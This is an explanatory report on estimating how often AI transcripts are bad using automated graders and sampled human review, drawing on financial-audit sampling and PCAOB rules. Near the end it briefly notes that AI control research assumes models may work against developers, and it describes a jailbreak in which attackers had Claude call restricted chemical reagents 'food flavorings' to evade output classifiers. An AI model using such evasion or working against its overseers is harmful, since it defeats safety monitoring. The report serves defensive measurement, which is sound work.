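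Unequal divisions sometimes did better, but they could do worse if the grader was confident about items on which human labels varied a lot. A cautious version of the pilot method reduced error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on people's preferences between two answers. For the 19 systems, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

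Their advice is less useful when bad items are very rare. Dividing the 1,000 reviews in proportion to group size would assign 10 to flagged items and reduce the standard error only from 316 to 315. Anyone using this grader to estimate prevalence needs to review a larger share of the flagged items than of the rest, even if they can only guess how much larger.

### Finding bad transcripts or counting them

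A developer that wants to find as many bad transcripts as possible should read the flags from the highest score down. Suppose the 500 highest-scoring flags include 40 of the 80 bad ones. Reading those would uncover ten times as many bad transcripts as reading 500 random flags. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use AI systems safely even if the systems may be working against their developers, also fix the share of outputs that people may audit and use those audits on the outputs that a monitor scores as most suspicious.

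Reviewers who read only the top 500 transcripts learn nothing about the ones ranked below them, because those had no chance of being selected. If the reviewers confirm 40 bad transcripts, they know there are at least 40 but don't know the total.

Medical researchers face the same conflict when they want both to estimate how common a disease is and to recruit patients for a trial. *Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) combines the two aims by assigning different notional costs to examining people with and without the disease, and compares two versions of this method under a fixed budget. The version that found the most cases also had the largest standard errors. The other found about as many cases as an earlier "ethical" scheme and seemed more efficient.

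A developer can also split the budget between the two aims. With 1,000 reviews, it could read all of the 500 highest-scoring flags and treat them as a separate group, as Karasan did with the first 200 passages. Neyman's rule would then assign the other 500 reviews to 61 of the remaining flags and 439 unflagged transcripts. The reviewers would find about 40 bad transcripts, and the standard error would be about 227. If Neyman's rule assigned the whole budget, they would find one or two, and the standard error would be 169. The mixed design would find more bad transcripts than 1,000 random reviews and have a lower standard error.

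Scores can also help reviewers find misses among the unflagged transcripts. If 15 of the 20 misses are among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts, drawing all 500 reviews from that group would raise the chance of finding at least one miss from 1% to 31%. Reviewers would still need to review some of the other 970,000 to estimate the total number of misses.

Sometimes reviewers have already used part of the budget on suspicious cases before anyone asks for an estimate. Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden (2021), in *A note on efficient audit sample selection*, propose a way to reuse those cases. The auditor limits how many new reviews can be added and how many old ones can be discarded. An algorithm then chooses which kinds of item to add or drop so that, among items with similar background characteristics, the chance of being in the final sample depends as little as possible on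 the initial test result. They applied the method to a register of business establishments used for energy statistics.

The method assumes that, among items with the same verdict and background, the reviewed ones are no more likely to be bad than the others. This would be false if a developer reviewed only its highest-scoring flags, unless it also grouped the flags by score.

### Sampling by risk score

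Pinterest estimates how much of what its users see breaks its rules by drawing a sample in which some posts are more likely to be selected than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had run daily for more than a year. The system measures prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content, so a post with a million views counts for more than one with ten.

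Pinterest selects each post with a probability roughly proportional to its views times a risk score from the company's existing safety models. The system adds a small constant to the score so that every post has some chance of selection. A language model then labels the selected posts, people check a random sample of those labels, and inverse-probability weights correct for the unequal selection. The risk scores affect which posts are selected, but Pinterest never uses them as labels.

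Dobi and colleagues give typical budgets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 labels a day for three policy areas. In production, using the risk score as well as the views increased the share of violations in the sample by 6.0 to 11.4 times. With these budgets, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. The company keeps the actual prevalence confidential.

Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% broke the rules, and drew samples of 10,000. Using the risk score to set each post's chance of selection narrowed the interval by 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few posts in each sample had such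 small chances of selection, and therefore such large weights, that they dominated the estimate.

The risk score can be out of date without biasing the result. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores less accurate, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval became 27% wider with moderate degradation and 63% wider with severe degradation.

The weights do not correct wrong labels, so false positives can still inflate the estimate when violations are rare. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. When prevalence appears to rise suddenly, it repeats the labelling and sends the posts that most influence the estimate to experts. Dobi and colleagues report that label quality often causes more day-to-day variation than sampling does,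 and that collecting more labels would not fix this.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide the items into groups and allocate reviews to each group in proportion to its size. Within each group, they use scores to favour items that the classifier seems likely to have got wrong. They consider Neyman's rule generally infeasible for this work because estimating the variation in each group would itself require many labels.

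They tested the method on six datasets. The last three columns below show how many random reviews each review was worth.

| Dataset | Classifier's error rate | Reviews | Groups only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
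| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

On the proprietary data, 500 reviews with the combined method gave about as precise an estimate as 3,150 random ones. On the breast cancer data, using the scores alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding groups made it better than random sampling. On a second set of handwritten digits, with 80 reviews, the scores alone scored higher than the combined method, at 3.4 against 2.2.

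The gains were largest on the two datasets with the fewest errors, which is encouraging for monitoring AI traffic. But even the lowest error rate in these tests was 44 times the prevalence in the million transcripts.

### When one of the two tests is unnecessary

Sometimes people should check a random sample without running the cheap test. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation*, Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues (2012) compared ways to spend a fixed budget on estimating how common a disease is. Spending it all on the accurate test gave a more precise estimate than double sampling, which uses both tests, when the cheap test had 80% sensitivity and specificity and cost a fifth as much as the accurate one, and at least 10% of people had the disease.

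A third design leaves out the accurate test and runs the cheap one twice on some or all of the people. The two results disagree more often when the test makes more errors, so the rate of disagreement can replace a comparison with the true results. If the cheap test was 99% accurate, the accurate one cost 500 times as much, and 1% of people had the disease, the standard error was 3.6 times smaller than with the better of the other two designs. When the accurate test cost only five times as much, the repeated test did worse.

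This approach requires a known relationship between sensitivity and specificity, and a test that doesn't tend to repeat its mistakes. A language model that misreads a transcript once may well misread it the same way again. Karasan's model classified every passage three times, and the majority classification still missed 43% of the operational ones. The method was also inaccurate for rare conditions. In one simulation with a true prevalence of 0.1%, the average estimate was 3.0%.

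For each item in turn, Ham and colleagues choose whether to use the AI's verdict, send the item straight to a person, or have a person check the AI's verdict. They stop once the evidence is strong enough to decide which of two possible values of prevalence is correct, for example whether a model breaks a safety policy at an acceptable rate or at a higher one. If human reviews are cheap, the method uses people for almost everything, and if they are very expensive, it relies almost entirely on the AI. In simulations, it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of those two extremes.

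The savings depend on knowing how often the AI gives each verdict for good and bad items. When nobody knows these rates in advance, Ham and colleagues estimate them from a pilot in which both the AI and people label every item. A random pilot drawn from the million transcripts would have the same shortage of bad examples as a random calibration set.

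## Studies comparing full-population testing with sampling in financial audits

In *Examining the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Full Population Testing versus Traditional Sampling*, Huang, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to purchase transactions from public sources. They found that full-population testing identified problematic transactions more effectively and efficiently than sampling.

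Almost any useful filter would produce a similar result, because it points auditors to purchases that are more likely to be wrong than randomly selected ones.

The result also depends on how a study defines a problematic purchase. If it means any purchase that breaks one of the filters, a program that applies the filters to every purchase will find them all, and no sample can find more. If a person decides by looking at the documents, the comparison does show which method finds more, but public purchase records rarely include the invoices and delivery notes that an auditor would use to confirm an error. In either case, the number of errors that the filters miss stays unknown unless somebody also examines purchases that the filters did not flag.

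### How Multidimensional Audit Data Selection works

*Multidimensional audit data selection (MADS)* (No, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for auditors that three of the four researchers behind that comparison had earlier helped to design. MADS came from a joint project of Rutgers Business School, the American and Canadian accountancy bodies and eight large accounting firms. Dauksas and No (2016), who presented an early version, wanted to solve the problem that software for finding unusual transactions often finds more of them than auditors can investigate.

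1. The auditors choose an objective, such as detecting fraud, then collect and clean the data.
2. Software searches the whole population for outliers, which are entries that look unlike the rest.
3. If there are too many outliers, the auditors apply a second set of filters. They write these to suit the industry, the type of transaction and the size of error that would matter.
4. The software gives each remaining entry a suspicion score and ranks the entries by it.
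5. The auditors investigate from the top of the ranking, going as far down as the risk, the cost and the time allow.
6. The auditors may also test a sample of the entries that the earlier steps set aside.

A suspicion score is usually a weighted count of the filters an entry breaks. With *n* filters, the score of entry *i* is

*s*ᵢ = *w*₁*x*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*x*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ᵢₙ

where *x* is 1 if the entry breaks that filter and 0 if it does not, and *w* is the filter's weight. Suppose weekend postings have a weight of 3 and risky words in the description have a weight of 2. An entry that somebody posted on a Sunday with the description "adjust per manager" might then score 5. The weights can come from probability estimates or from the auditors' own judgement.

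According to IMA's *AICPA seeks to develop standards for use of data analytics in auditing* (2016), the project hoped to justify less testing of the entries that remain after auditors remove the high-risk ones. Only the sixth step, which samples those remaining entries, provides direct evidence about them, and Dauksas and No made it optional. They also let auditors choose the sample by risk instead of at random. Sampling by risk is a good way to look for misses, but estimating their number would require the weighting that Pinterest and Karasan used.

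In *Essays toward the development, implementation, testing, and automation of risk-based full population...*, Freiman (2020) tried this kind of ranking on the ledgers of a multinational bank and a multinational manufacturer. At the manufacturer, the auditors were to test about as many entries as in a traditional sample, but choose the riskiest ones instead of selecting at random. At the bank, the filters identified accounting irregularities and one instance of fraud. Freiman also warns that auditors who do not fully understand the risks they are targeting may misapply the method and miss suspicious records.

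### Whether the unflagged entries are free of error

Freiman, Kim and Vasarhelyi (2022) applied MADS to changes in a general ledger. They write in *Full Population Testing* that the method shows exactly which part of the population is "error-free with respect to the auditors' tests".

Read literally, this is true by definition, since an entry that passes every filter has none of the faults they detect. It would be much more useful to know whether the unflagged entries are correct. Wei, Cho and colleagues come closest to testing that in *Outlier Detection in Auditing*, where they ran a second method over a ledger that auditors had already scored with filters.

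The ledger came from a real company and had 521,283 entries for 2019. The company's auditors had set their high-risk threshold at the 75th percentile of the suspicion scores, which selected 79 entries. (The percentile presumably refers to distinct scores, because a quarter of the entries would be about 130,000.) They then chose six account categories in which the filters had rated most entries low-risk.

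Wei and colleagues searched those categories for outliers without using any of the auditors' rules. One algorithm flagged entries that were unlike their neighbours, and a simple formula flagged accounts with extreme balances. Another algorithm, K-Modes, detected rare combinations of account, document type and user, even if each element was common by itself. The auditors investigated the outliers worth more than $10,000 and rated their risk as low, medium or high.

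| Type of outlier | Investigated | Rated medium or high risk | Rated higher than under the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual entries | 41 | 7 | 0 |
| Accounts | 50 | 41 | 5 |
| Combinations | 43 | 30 | 29 |

The filters had underrated 29 of the 30 combinations that the auditors considered risky. This is strong evidence that auditors can consider an item risky even when its suspicion score is low. It is weaker evidence of actual errors, because the auditors rated risk and did not count misstatements. They also knew that an algorithm had singled out these items, which may have raised their ratings.

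The filters did better on individual entries, none of which moved up. Wei and colleagues suggest that this may be because the auditors could not tell why the algorithm had picked those entries and so relied on what they already knew.

Wei and colleagues tested their methods by planting known errors in a fictional hotel's ledger that contained no fraud. They used seven classes of account with 34,257 entries in total, and added errors equal to 1%, 3% or 5% of the entries. Each planted error combined values that were individually ordinary but did not belong together, so a filter that looks at one field at a time would catch few of them.

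K-Modes did well. In its worst result, 65 of the top 100 items were planted errors, when a perfect method would have had 100. The algorithm that compares entries with their neighbours did much worse, although it caught some errors that K-Modes missed. The test favours K-Modes, because breaking the links between fields creates the kind of unusual combinations that K-Modes searches for. Planting errors makes it possible to count misses, but it does not show how many errors of that kind a real ledger contains.

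Auditors could check the unflagged entries directly by sampling them. If a random sample of 60 had no errors, they could say with 95% confidence only that up to about 25,000 of the roughly 521,000 entries outside the top 79 were wrong. The filters removed so few entries that auditors would need the same sample sizes without them. A full-population test can show auditors where to look first, but it doesn't reduce the number of random checks they need to vouch for the rest.

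### Outlier detection in a live audit

Fulcer, Gu and colleagues say in *Application of Outlier Detection Methods in Audit Analytics* that identifying false negatives in a large dataset is impractical, because people would have to assess every entry the algorithm classified as normal. Auditors can still compare algorithms without knowing how many risky entries each one missed. If every algorithm selects 100 entries from the same ledger, the one that selects the largest number of risky entries misses the fewest.

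An auditor picked out 48 "obvious outliers", such as entries with extreme values, from one company's revenue records. Fulcer and colleagues then ran eight algorithms on the same records, using 265 combinations of settings. The best version had 21 of the 48 in its top 100, while one algorithm found none of them with any settings. Saying that software checked every transaction therefore means very little unless the reader also knows which software and settings were used.

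Fulcer and colleagues keep only the algorithms that find enough of the obvious outliers, remove those outliers from the data, and run the chosen algorithms again to look for less obvious ones. They accept that this may make the method less likely to find kinds of problems the auditors have never considered.

They also tried this during an audit of a company whose financial year ended in autumn 2023. The auditors tested 40 transactions that the algorithms had selected. One had no supporting documents, and four had no matching payment. After two weeks of follow-up, the documents were still missing, and the auditors had established that the undocumented transaction had been processed against the company's business rules. One of the other four still had no matching payment.

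The auditors considered the undocumented transaction an important and unusual finding. But the 5% rate of unresolved transactions (two in 40) is hard to interpret without comparing it to a random sample of 40 from the same ledger. If 5% of all the company's transactions had problems like these, a random sample would have found about as many.

### Checking the books against a model of the books

Another design uses past bookkeeping as the standard. *A Full Population Auditing Method Based on Machine Learning* (2022) trained a model on data from 14,681 travel expenses that staff at a large Chinese state-owned company had assigned to 16 accounts in 2020. The model then assigned 10,738 expenses from 2021 to accounts, and the method marked an expense as abnormal if the staff had chosen a different account.

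A disagreement could mean that either the staff or the model made a mistake. Agreement doesn't prove that an expense was recorded correctly, either. If the staff had been putting some type of expense in the wrong account throughout 2020, the model would have learned to do the same and would not have flagged the mistake in 2021. The test also left out kinds of expenses that were new in 2021, such as those involving a new account or department. I expect staff to be least sure of the rules for these, so the "full population" may have excluded some of the expenses most likely to be wrong.

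### Reading every customer statement

Software can compare ledgers as they are, but often not invoices and statements. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence*, Vasudevan and Natarajan (2026) used an AI model trained on 20 example statements to read 500 PDF credit card statements, all from one issuer and in much the same layout. The model extracted the balance, minimum payment and due date from each statement, and a program compared these values with the company's own records.

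The comparison produced six exceptions, two for each field. Auditors confirmed that all six were real discrepancies between what the company had told its customers and what its records showed.

The paper reports an extraction accuracy of 1.00, after auditors checked 20 of the 500 statements by hand. Even if they found no mistakes in those 20, the error rate across all 500 could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, or about 70 statements.

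The list of exceptions is better evidence, because if the model misreads a correct statement, the extracted value will almost always disagree with the company's records and raise a false exception. The program compared 1,500 values and raised no false exceptions, which suggests that the model misread fewer than about 0.2% of them. Vasudevan and Natarajan also report rare errors due to formatting, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The figure applies only to statements like these. They did not test scanned documents separately, and they expect more difficulty with unusual layouts.

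A misreading can also hide a real discrepancy, but only if the value the model reads matches the records. This could happen if a statement shows the due date twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, and the model reads the correct one. Even an accurate reading would not reveal an error in the company's records that the statement repeats.

So extraction errors mostly create extra work. On 100,000 statements, a misreading rate of 1% would produce about 3,000 false exceptions.

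Wang and Vasudevan, in *From Sampling to Continuous Assurance*, describe the project as expanding coverage from about 0.5% of the population to all of it. But the pilot covered 500 statements, the same number that the manual process in the original paper reviewed each quarter out of about 100,000. Auditors who read those 500 statements carefully should have found the same six discrepancies. The pilot shows that software can read statements accurately on one layout, but the benefit of reading all 100,000 is a projection.

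### What exceptions cost

Vasudevan and Natarajan estimate that manual testing costs $127,500 a year, while the automated test costs $9,000 to set up and about $5,000 a year for 100,000 statements. For the manual figure, they assume 15 minutes per statement at $85 an hour, then multiply by three auditors, as though each auditor reviewed every statement. If the auditors divided the statements among themselves, the cost would be $42,500 a year.

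The cost figure for the automated test covers computing but not the auditors' time. At the pilot's rate of six exceptions in 500 statements, 100,000 statements would produce 1,200 exceptions. Investigating each for 15 minutes would take 300 hours and cost $25,500. If the manual test costs $42,500, this extra work reduces the annual saving from $37,500 to $12,000. Some exceptions would take far longer, like the transaction that Fulcer and colleagues could not resolve in two weeks.

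The automated test still looks much cheaper per discrepancy. At the same error rate, the manual process would find about 24 discrepancies a year at around $1,800 each, and the automated one would find 1,200 at around $25 each. A company may not want to pay for all 1,200, but audit rules also affect how many exceptions an auditor may leave alone.

Auditors can keep the list of flagged entries short by raising the threshold. Wei and colleagues took at most 100 outliers from each search, then dropped any worth less than $10,000. A dollar minimum like this can hide a fault that recurs in many small entries, as happened at the manufacturer whose auditors had sampled only its larger purchases.

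Long lists may also affect how well auditors work. Dauksas and No say that auditors tend to suffer from information overload when they face many suspicious transactions, but give no measurements. An experiment could give auditors lists with the same real errors but different numbers of false alarms, and count how many errors they caught.

Preparing the data also takes time. In *How firms are delivering value with audit data analytics* (Journal of Accountancy, 2020), Ed Wilkins, a Deloitte partner who helped lead the firm's audit analytics, says that a complex analytic usually adds hours to the audit in its first year because the client has to locate the data and the auditors have to reconcile and format it. He hopes to break even on hours in the second year, and says that by the third, testing everything usually takes less time than sampling. These are one practitioner's estimates for a service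 his firm sells, and they exclude the cost of the technology, which he describes as quite high.

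## What audit rules require when every transaction is tested

American audit rules have long covered how to plan a sample and evaluate its results, but until recently they did not cover what an auditor should do with exceptions found by testing every item. The PCAOB addressed this in 2024 by amending two standards, AS 1105 on audit evidence and AS 2301 on how auditors respond to risk. The arguments over the amendments are a good record of what regulators and audit firms think can go wrong with such a test.

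The PCAOB began studying auditors' use of data and technology in 2017 and proposed amendments to its auditing standards in June 2023. The board explained in *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) that it acted because auditors might run software over a company's records and then sign an opinion without enough evidence to support it. It adopted the amendments unanimously on 12 June 2024. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, approved them on 20 August in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024).

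The new rules apply to audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, so the 2026 audit is the first affected for a company whose financial year follows the calendar. The PCAOB's current agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, includes no project to reopen either standard, though the staff plan to write guidance on how companies and auditors use what the PCAOB calls "super intelligence".

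The amendments do not require anyone to use software. An investor group wanted the PCAOB to require certain tools, but the board considered that outside the project's scope.

### Checking that the data are reliable

Auditors who test every transaction usually get the data from the company they are auditing. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), six American firms that belong to global networks reported an average of about 18 analytic tools each in 2023, up from 13 in 2018. All the tools used company data, and only about a fifth also used data from third parties. The PCAOB's investor advisers worried that auditors might rely too heavily on what companies gave them.

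Auditors already had to check information that a company produced itself. The new paragraph .10A of AS 1105 covers information that the company received from someone else and gave to the auditor in electronic form, such as purchase orders, shipping documents and cash receipts. Because the company could have changed this information, auditors must find out where it came from and what the company did with it. They must also test either the information for changes or the company's controls over it. Some changes, such as converting dates to the American format, are harmless, but deleting records or altering amounts is not.

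This paragraph of the rule caused the most trouble. The 2023 draft required auditors to test either the company's controls or its "procedures", and the audit firm RSM (2023) said it was unclear what testing procedures would involve. RSM wanted auditors to be able to check the data directly, for example by confirming an order with the customer or watching the company log in to its online bank account. The PCAOB added direct testing to the final version.

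KPMG (2024) then complained to the SEC that the new option seemed to require auditors to compare electronic data with the original records, even when they have no reason to suspect a change. Many companies keep no separate originals. If they also lack controls aimed at this risk, KPMG could not tell how an auditor was supposed to comply. The SEC replied that an original record can itself be electronic, that auditors can adjust their testing to the risk, and that companies need not create controls just to satisfy their auditors. It also encouraged the PCAOB to publish guidance.

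Audit firms still had questions a year later. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the auditors of American public companies, wrote a letter asking for a one-year delay to paragraph .10A (CAQ, 2025). The PCAOB kept the date but relaxed enforcement in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). Auditors may now skip the separate test if they conclude there is no more than a remote possibility that changes have made the information unreliable. They must base that conclusion on the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information and the results of their other work.

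The PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) gives the example of an auditor who tests a large number of small operating expenses against PDF invoices from many unrelated suppliers. Because the risk is low and the company stores the invoices exactly as they arrive, the auditor does not need to test them for changes. That seems sensible for small expenses, but the low risk is the auditor's judgement, not a measured error rate.

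### Whether auditors must investigate every exception

The PCAOB expected that a test of a whole population might return dozens or hundreds of exceptions. Under the amended AS 2301, auditors must determine whether the exceptions, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. The standard does not specify how many exceptions they must examine or how they must examine them.

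RSM and the Center for Audit Quality both asked the PCAOB to confirm that auditors may sample the exceptions when these are similar enough for a sample to represent the rest. CAQ (2023) thought this confirmation would make auditors more confident about testing whole populations. A firm that replaced a sample of 60 sales with a full test could otherwise have to investigate 300 exceptions.

The PCAOB declined to write a rule, saying that circumstances vary too much. In its reply, published in the SEC notice, it accepted that auditors can sometimes group exceptions with a common characteristic and investigate them together. Its example is differences between invoices and payments caused by changes in exchange rates, where the contracts allow for this and the company has accounted for it properly. Grouping may be inappropriate when the exceptions are unrelated. The board also said that auditors'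 procedures, "including the means of selecting items", must produce enough evidence. Its standards recognise sampling as a means of selection, so this appears to permit sampling within a suitable group, though the board never said so explicitly.

The firms also wanted to know whether more testing is needed when a test finds no exceptions. CAQ thought a well-designed test of the whole population, using reliable data, should need no further testing. RSM thought a clean result would be enough in some situations but not in others. The PCAOB would not say when it would be enough, but gave an example where it might not be. An auditor who has matched the quantities invoiced to the quantities shipped using the company's own records may still need to examine a sample of purchase orders and cash receipts that came from outside the company.

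When auditors select specific items to test, a separate rule requires them to consider whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a material misstatement and, if so, to test for it. In Wei and colleagues' ledger, the filters gave every entry a suspicion score but selected only 79. It seems unlikely that scoring the other entries counts as testing them in the sense the rule intends. If it does not, the auditors could not ignore those entries solely because their scores were low.

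RSM also raised the problem that auditors sometimes change an analysis after seeing the results. Suppose an auditor first flags any difference over $1 and gets 300 exceptions, then raises the limit to $100 and gets 20. The second limit may be more sensible, or the auditor may have wanted a shorter list. The PCAOB acknowledged the question but added no rule about it.

### Using one procedure for several purposes

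Audit rules distinguish between looking for risks and testing whether the figures are right. For the most serious risks, including fraud, auditors must perform a test of details, which means applying procedures to the items in an account. They cannot rely only on comparing figures with what they expected.

An auditor can use the same software analysis to look for risks and test figures. In the PCAOB's example, an analysis of a company's purchasing shows how much the company paid to new suppliers, which may reveal a risk. It also matches approved orders to invoices and payments for every item, which tests whether the expenses were real. Under the amended AS 1105, an auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes "should achieve each objective of the procedure". The auditor therefore can't rely on a chart of payments to new suppliers to test those payments, even if it is a good way to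 find risks.

The draft would have required auditors to design the procedure for each purpose. CAQ pointed out that auditors often learn things from an analysis that they had not planned to look for. The PCAOB removed the reference to design but kept the requirement to achieve each objective.

Firms also disputed what counts as an "item". The draft described a test of details as work on "individual items" and contrasted it with analytical procedures, which generally do not examine items one by one. Several firms objected that this distinction no longer worked because software can now calculate an expected value for every item, and the PCAOB removed the contrast. The final text refers to items in an account and gives the date, amount or contractual terms of a transaction as examples.

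KPMG asked whether an "item" is a transaction or a characteristic of one, because the answer could affect whether a procedure qualifies as a test of details. The PCAOB had already said that defining "item" was impractical. The SEC thought KPMG had misunderstood the amendment. It left auditors to choose the level of detail that suits each audit.

KPMG's question still matters for anyone claiming to have tested 100% of transactions, because a program that compares only invoice and payment amounts will not show whether sales were recorded in the right year. The amended standard addresses this indirectly by requiring procedures appropriate to the objective.

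### When 300 sales do not match

Suppose a company recorded 200,000 sales last year. The auditor's software tries to match each one to a shipping record and a cash receipt, and fails for 300 of them. The auditor sorts the 300 by apparent cause. (The figures are invented.)

| Apparent cause | Sales | A reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|
| The payment differs slightly because of exchange rates | 180 | Check the contracts and recalculate the differences as a group |
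| The goods shipped but the customer has not paid | 90 | Look for later payments, or ask customers to confirm the debt |
| There is no shipping record | 30 | Investigate each sale |

The company's staff may be able to explain many of these, but the auditor needs evidence beyond their word. A sample might provide it for the 90 unpaid sales. If the auditor checked 60 at random and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that no more than two of the other 30 were wrong.

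Sorting the exceptions before sampling can make the auditor much more likely to examine fictitious sales. If three of the 300 sales were fictitious, a random sample of 60 from the whole list would miss all three about half the time. If those three were among the 30 sales with no shipping records, the auditor would examine all 30.

Suppose the auditor finds that the company recorded 12 of the 30 sales in December but didn't ship the goods until January. Those 12 sales total $90,000. The auditor doesn't need to project this amount to the other sales, as they would with a sample, because the software looked for a shipping record for every sale. They add the $90,000 to the other misstatements and consider whether the total is material. They must also consider why staff could record sales before the goods were shipped, since this may be a weakness in the company's controls even if $90,000 is too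 small to matter.

If one of the 30 sales turns out to be fictitious, the auditor can rely less on the 199,700 that matched, because whoever invented it may have produced better paperwork for others. PCAOB standards require auditors to revise their risk assessment when they find evidence that contradicts it.

To find goods that the company shipped but never invoiced, the auditor would have to start with the shipping records and match them to recorded sales.

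### What a clean match proves if the shipping records are false

Even if all 200,000 sales match their shipping records, some of the sales may be fake, because an employee could invent both a sale and a matching shipping record. An auditor who sampled that sale and checked it against the same record would also have passed it, so testing every sale leaves this non-sampling risk unchanged.

Cash receipts are better evidence if the auditor can establish that they came from the bank. In another example from the PCAOB staff guidance, an auditor compares all settled sales with cash receipts. The company gets the receipts through an automatic feed from its bank and converts them to a format its accounting system can use. Because the company has processed the data, the auditor has to test it. They can compare a selection of receipts with bank statements they have already found reliable, or test the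 company's controls over the feed.

If the auditor chooses the first option, the test of every sale depends on a sample of receipts. The guidance doesn't suggest a sample size. If the auditor compared 60 randomly chosen receipts out of 200,000 with the bank statements and found no differences, up to 4.9% of the receipts, or about 9,800, could be false at 95% confidence. The auditor could do better by getting a complete file directly from the bank and having software compare every receipt. The PCAOB accepts comparisons with information auditors get directly from outside sources.

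The example covers only settled sales. A fictitious sale that nobody has paid for would be unsettled, so the auditor would need other evidence for unsettled sales, such as confirmation from the customers.

### What inspectors have found

PCAOB inspectors had already found auditors breaking the existing rules in two of these areas. According to the SEC notice, some auditors had not properly evaluated the relevance and reliability of company data, and some had not properly evaluated items that their analytics identified. The PCAOB cites staff reports on its 2020, 2021 and 2022 inspections, but the notice does not give the number of audits involved, so the findings don't show how common these mistakes are. Inspectors have had little chance to examine audits under the amended rules, because the first full calendar-year audits are not finished.

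For Britain, the notice cites a 2017 FRC review, which found that analytics were less common in audits of 2015 accounts than the market might have expected. Auditors used them most often to test journal entries. These findings don't show how well firms validated the tools.

Uncertainty about the rules may have discouraged some firms from relying on full-population tests. In a survey described in the notice, auditors were cautious about analytics because no rules explicitly covered them, and they reported performing tests of details both with and without analytics. In a survey of Norwegian auditors, firms did not require advanced tools partly because they were unsure how regulators would view the evidence. But respondents to a third survey did not often mention regulation as an obstacle.

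The amendments do not require auditors to measure how many errors an analytic misses. They also leave it to each firm to decide, through its system of quality control, whether a tool is suitable. A separate PCAOB standard on quality control, QC 1000, covers firms' technological resources and takes effect on 15 December 2026.

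## Tests of how accurately automated graders judge AI traffic

To measure a grader's error rates, a developer has to know which transcripts are bad. Nobody knows that for a month of real traffic, so every published figure depends on a substitute. Developers have used human reviewers' labels, attacks they staged, incidents they had already discovered, and the verdicts of a stronger AI model. A grader might catch 95% of staged attacks and far fewer real ones, so a sensitivity figure is of little use to readers who don't know which substitute the developer used.

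### Screening for misuse in two stages

A large language model is good at spotting misuse, such as requests for help with hacking or chemical weapons, but running one on every conversation is expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that doing so could double the cost of a service if the grader is about as capable as the model it checks.

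A cascade reduces the cost by running a cheap grader on everything and a more accurate one on only part of the traffic:

average cost = cost of first stage + (share passed on × cost of second stage)

In the simplest version, the cascade flags a transcript only if both stages do. The cascade's sensitivity is then the first stage's sensitivity multiplied by the second stage's sensitivity on the bad transcripts that the first stage flagged.

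Suppose, in the earlier example of a million transcripts with 100 bad ones, that the first stage has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the second has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Bad transcripts flagged | Good transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 95 | 49,995 |
| Second stage alone | 90 | 9,999 |
| Both in a cascade | 86 | 500 |

The expensive grader reads only 5% of the traffic, and the cascade raises a twentieth as many false alarms as that grader would alone, but the cascade misses about four more bad transcripts.

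The estimate of 500 false alarms is probably too low. The good transcripts that reach the second stage are those that already looked suspicious, so the second stage is likely to misjudge more of them than its usual 1%. If it misjudged 10%, there would be 5,000 false alarms.

The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses, because it never receives the five bad transcripts that the first stage failed to flag. Developers therefore set a low threshold for flagging in the first stage.

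### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. It trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what Claude may help with. Claude may help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making certain restricted chemicals. The classifiers block the conversations they flag, so a false positive means Claude refuses a harmless request.

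Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares them with a 2026 successor:

| | First generation | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless queries | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Refusals per million harmless queries | 3,800 | 500 |

The original system checked the user's messages and Claude's replies separately, and attackers exploited this. Some got Claude to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which made the reply look innocent to a classifier that had not seen the request. Anthropic built a new classifier that reads both sides together. In tests by human attackers, it cut the number of successful attacks by more than half, but it needed 50% more computation.

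A two-stage cascade brought compute use back down. An activation probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with the new classifier's. Anthropic found that the probe and the classifier each catch some attacks that the other misses.

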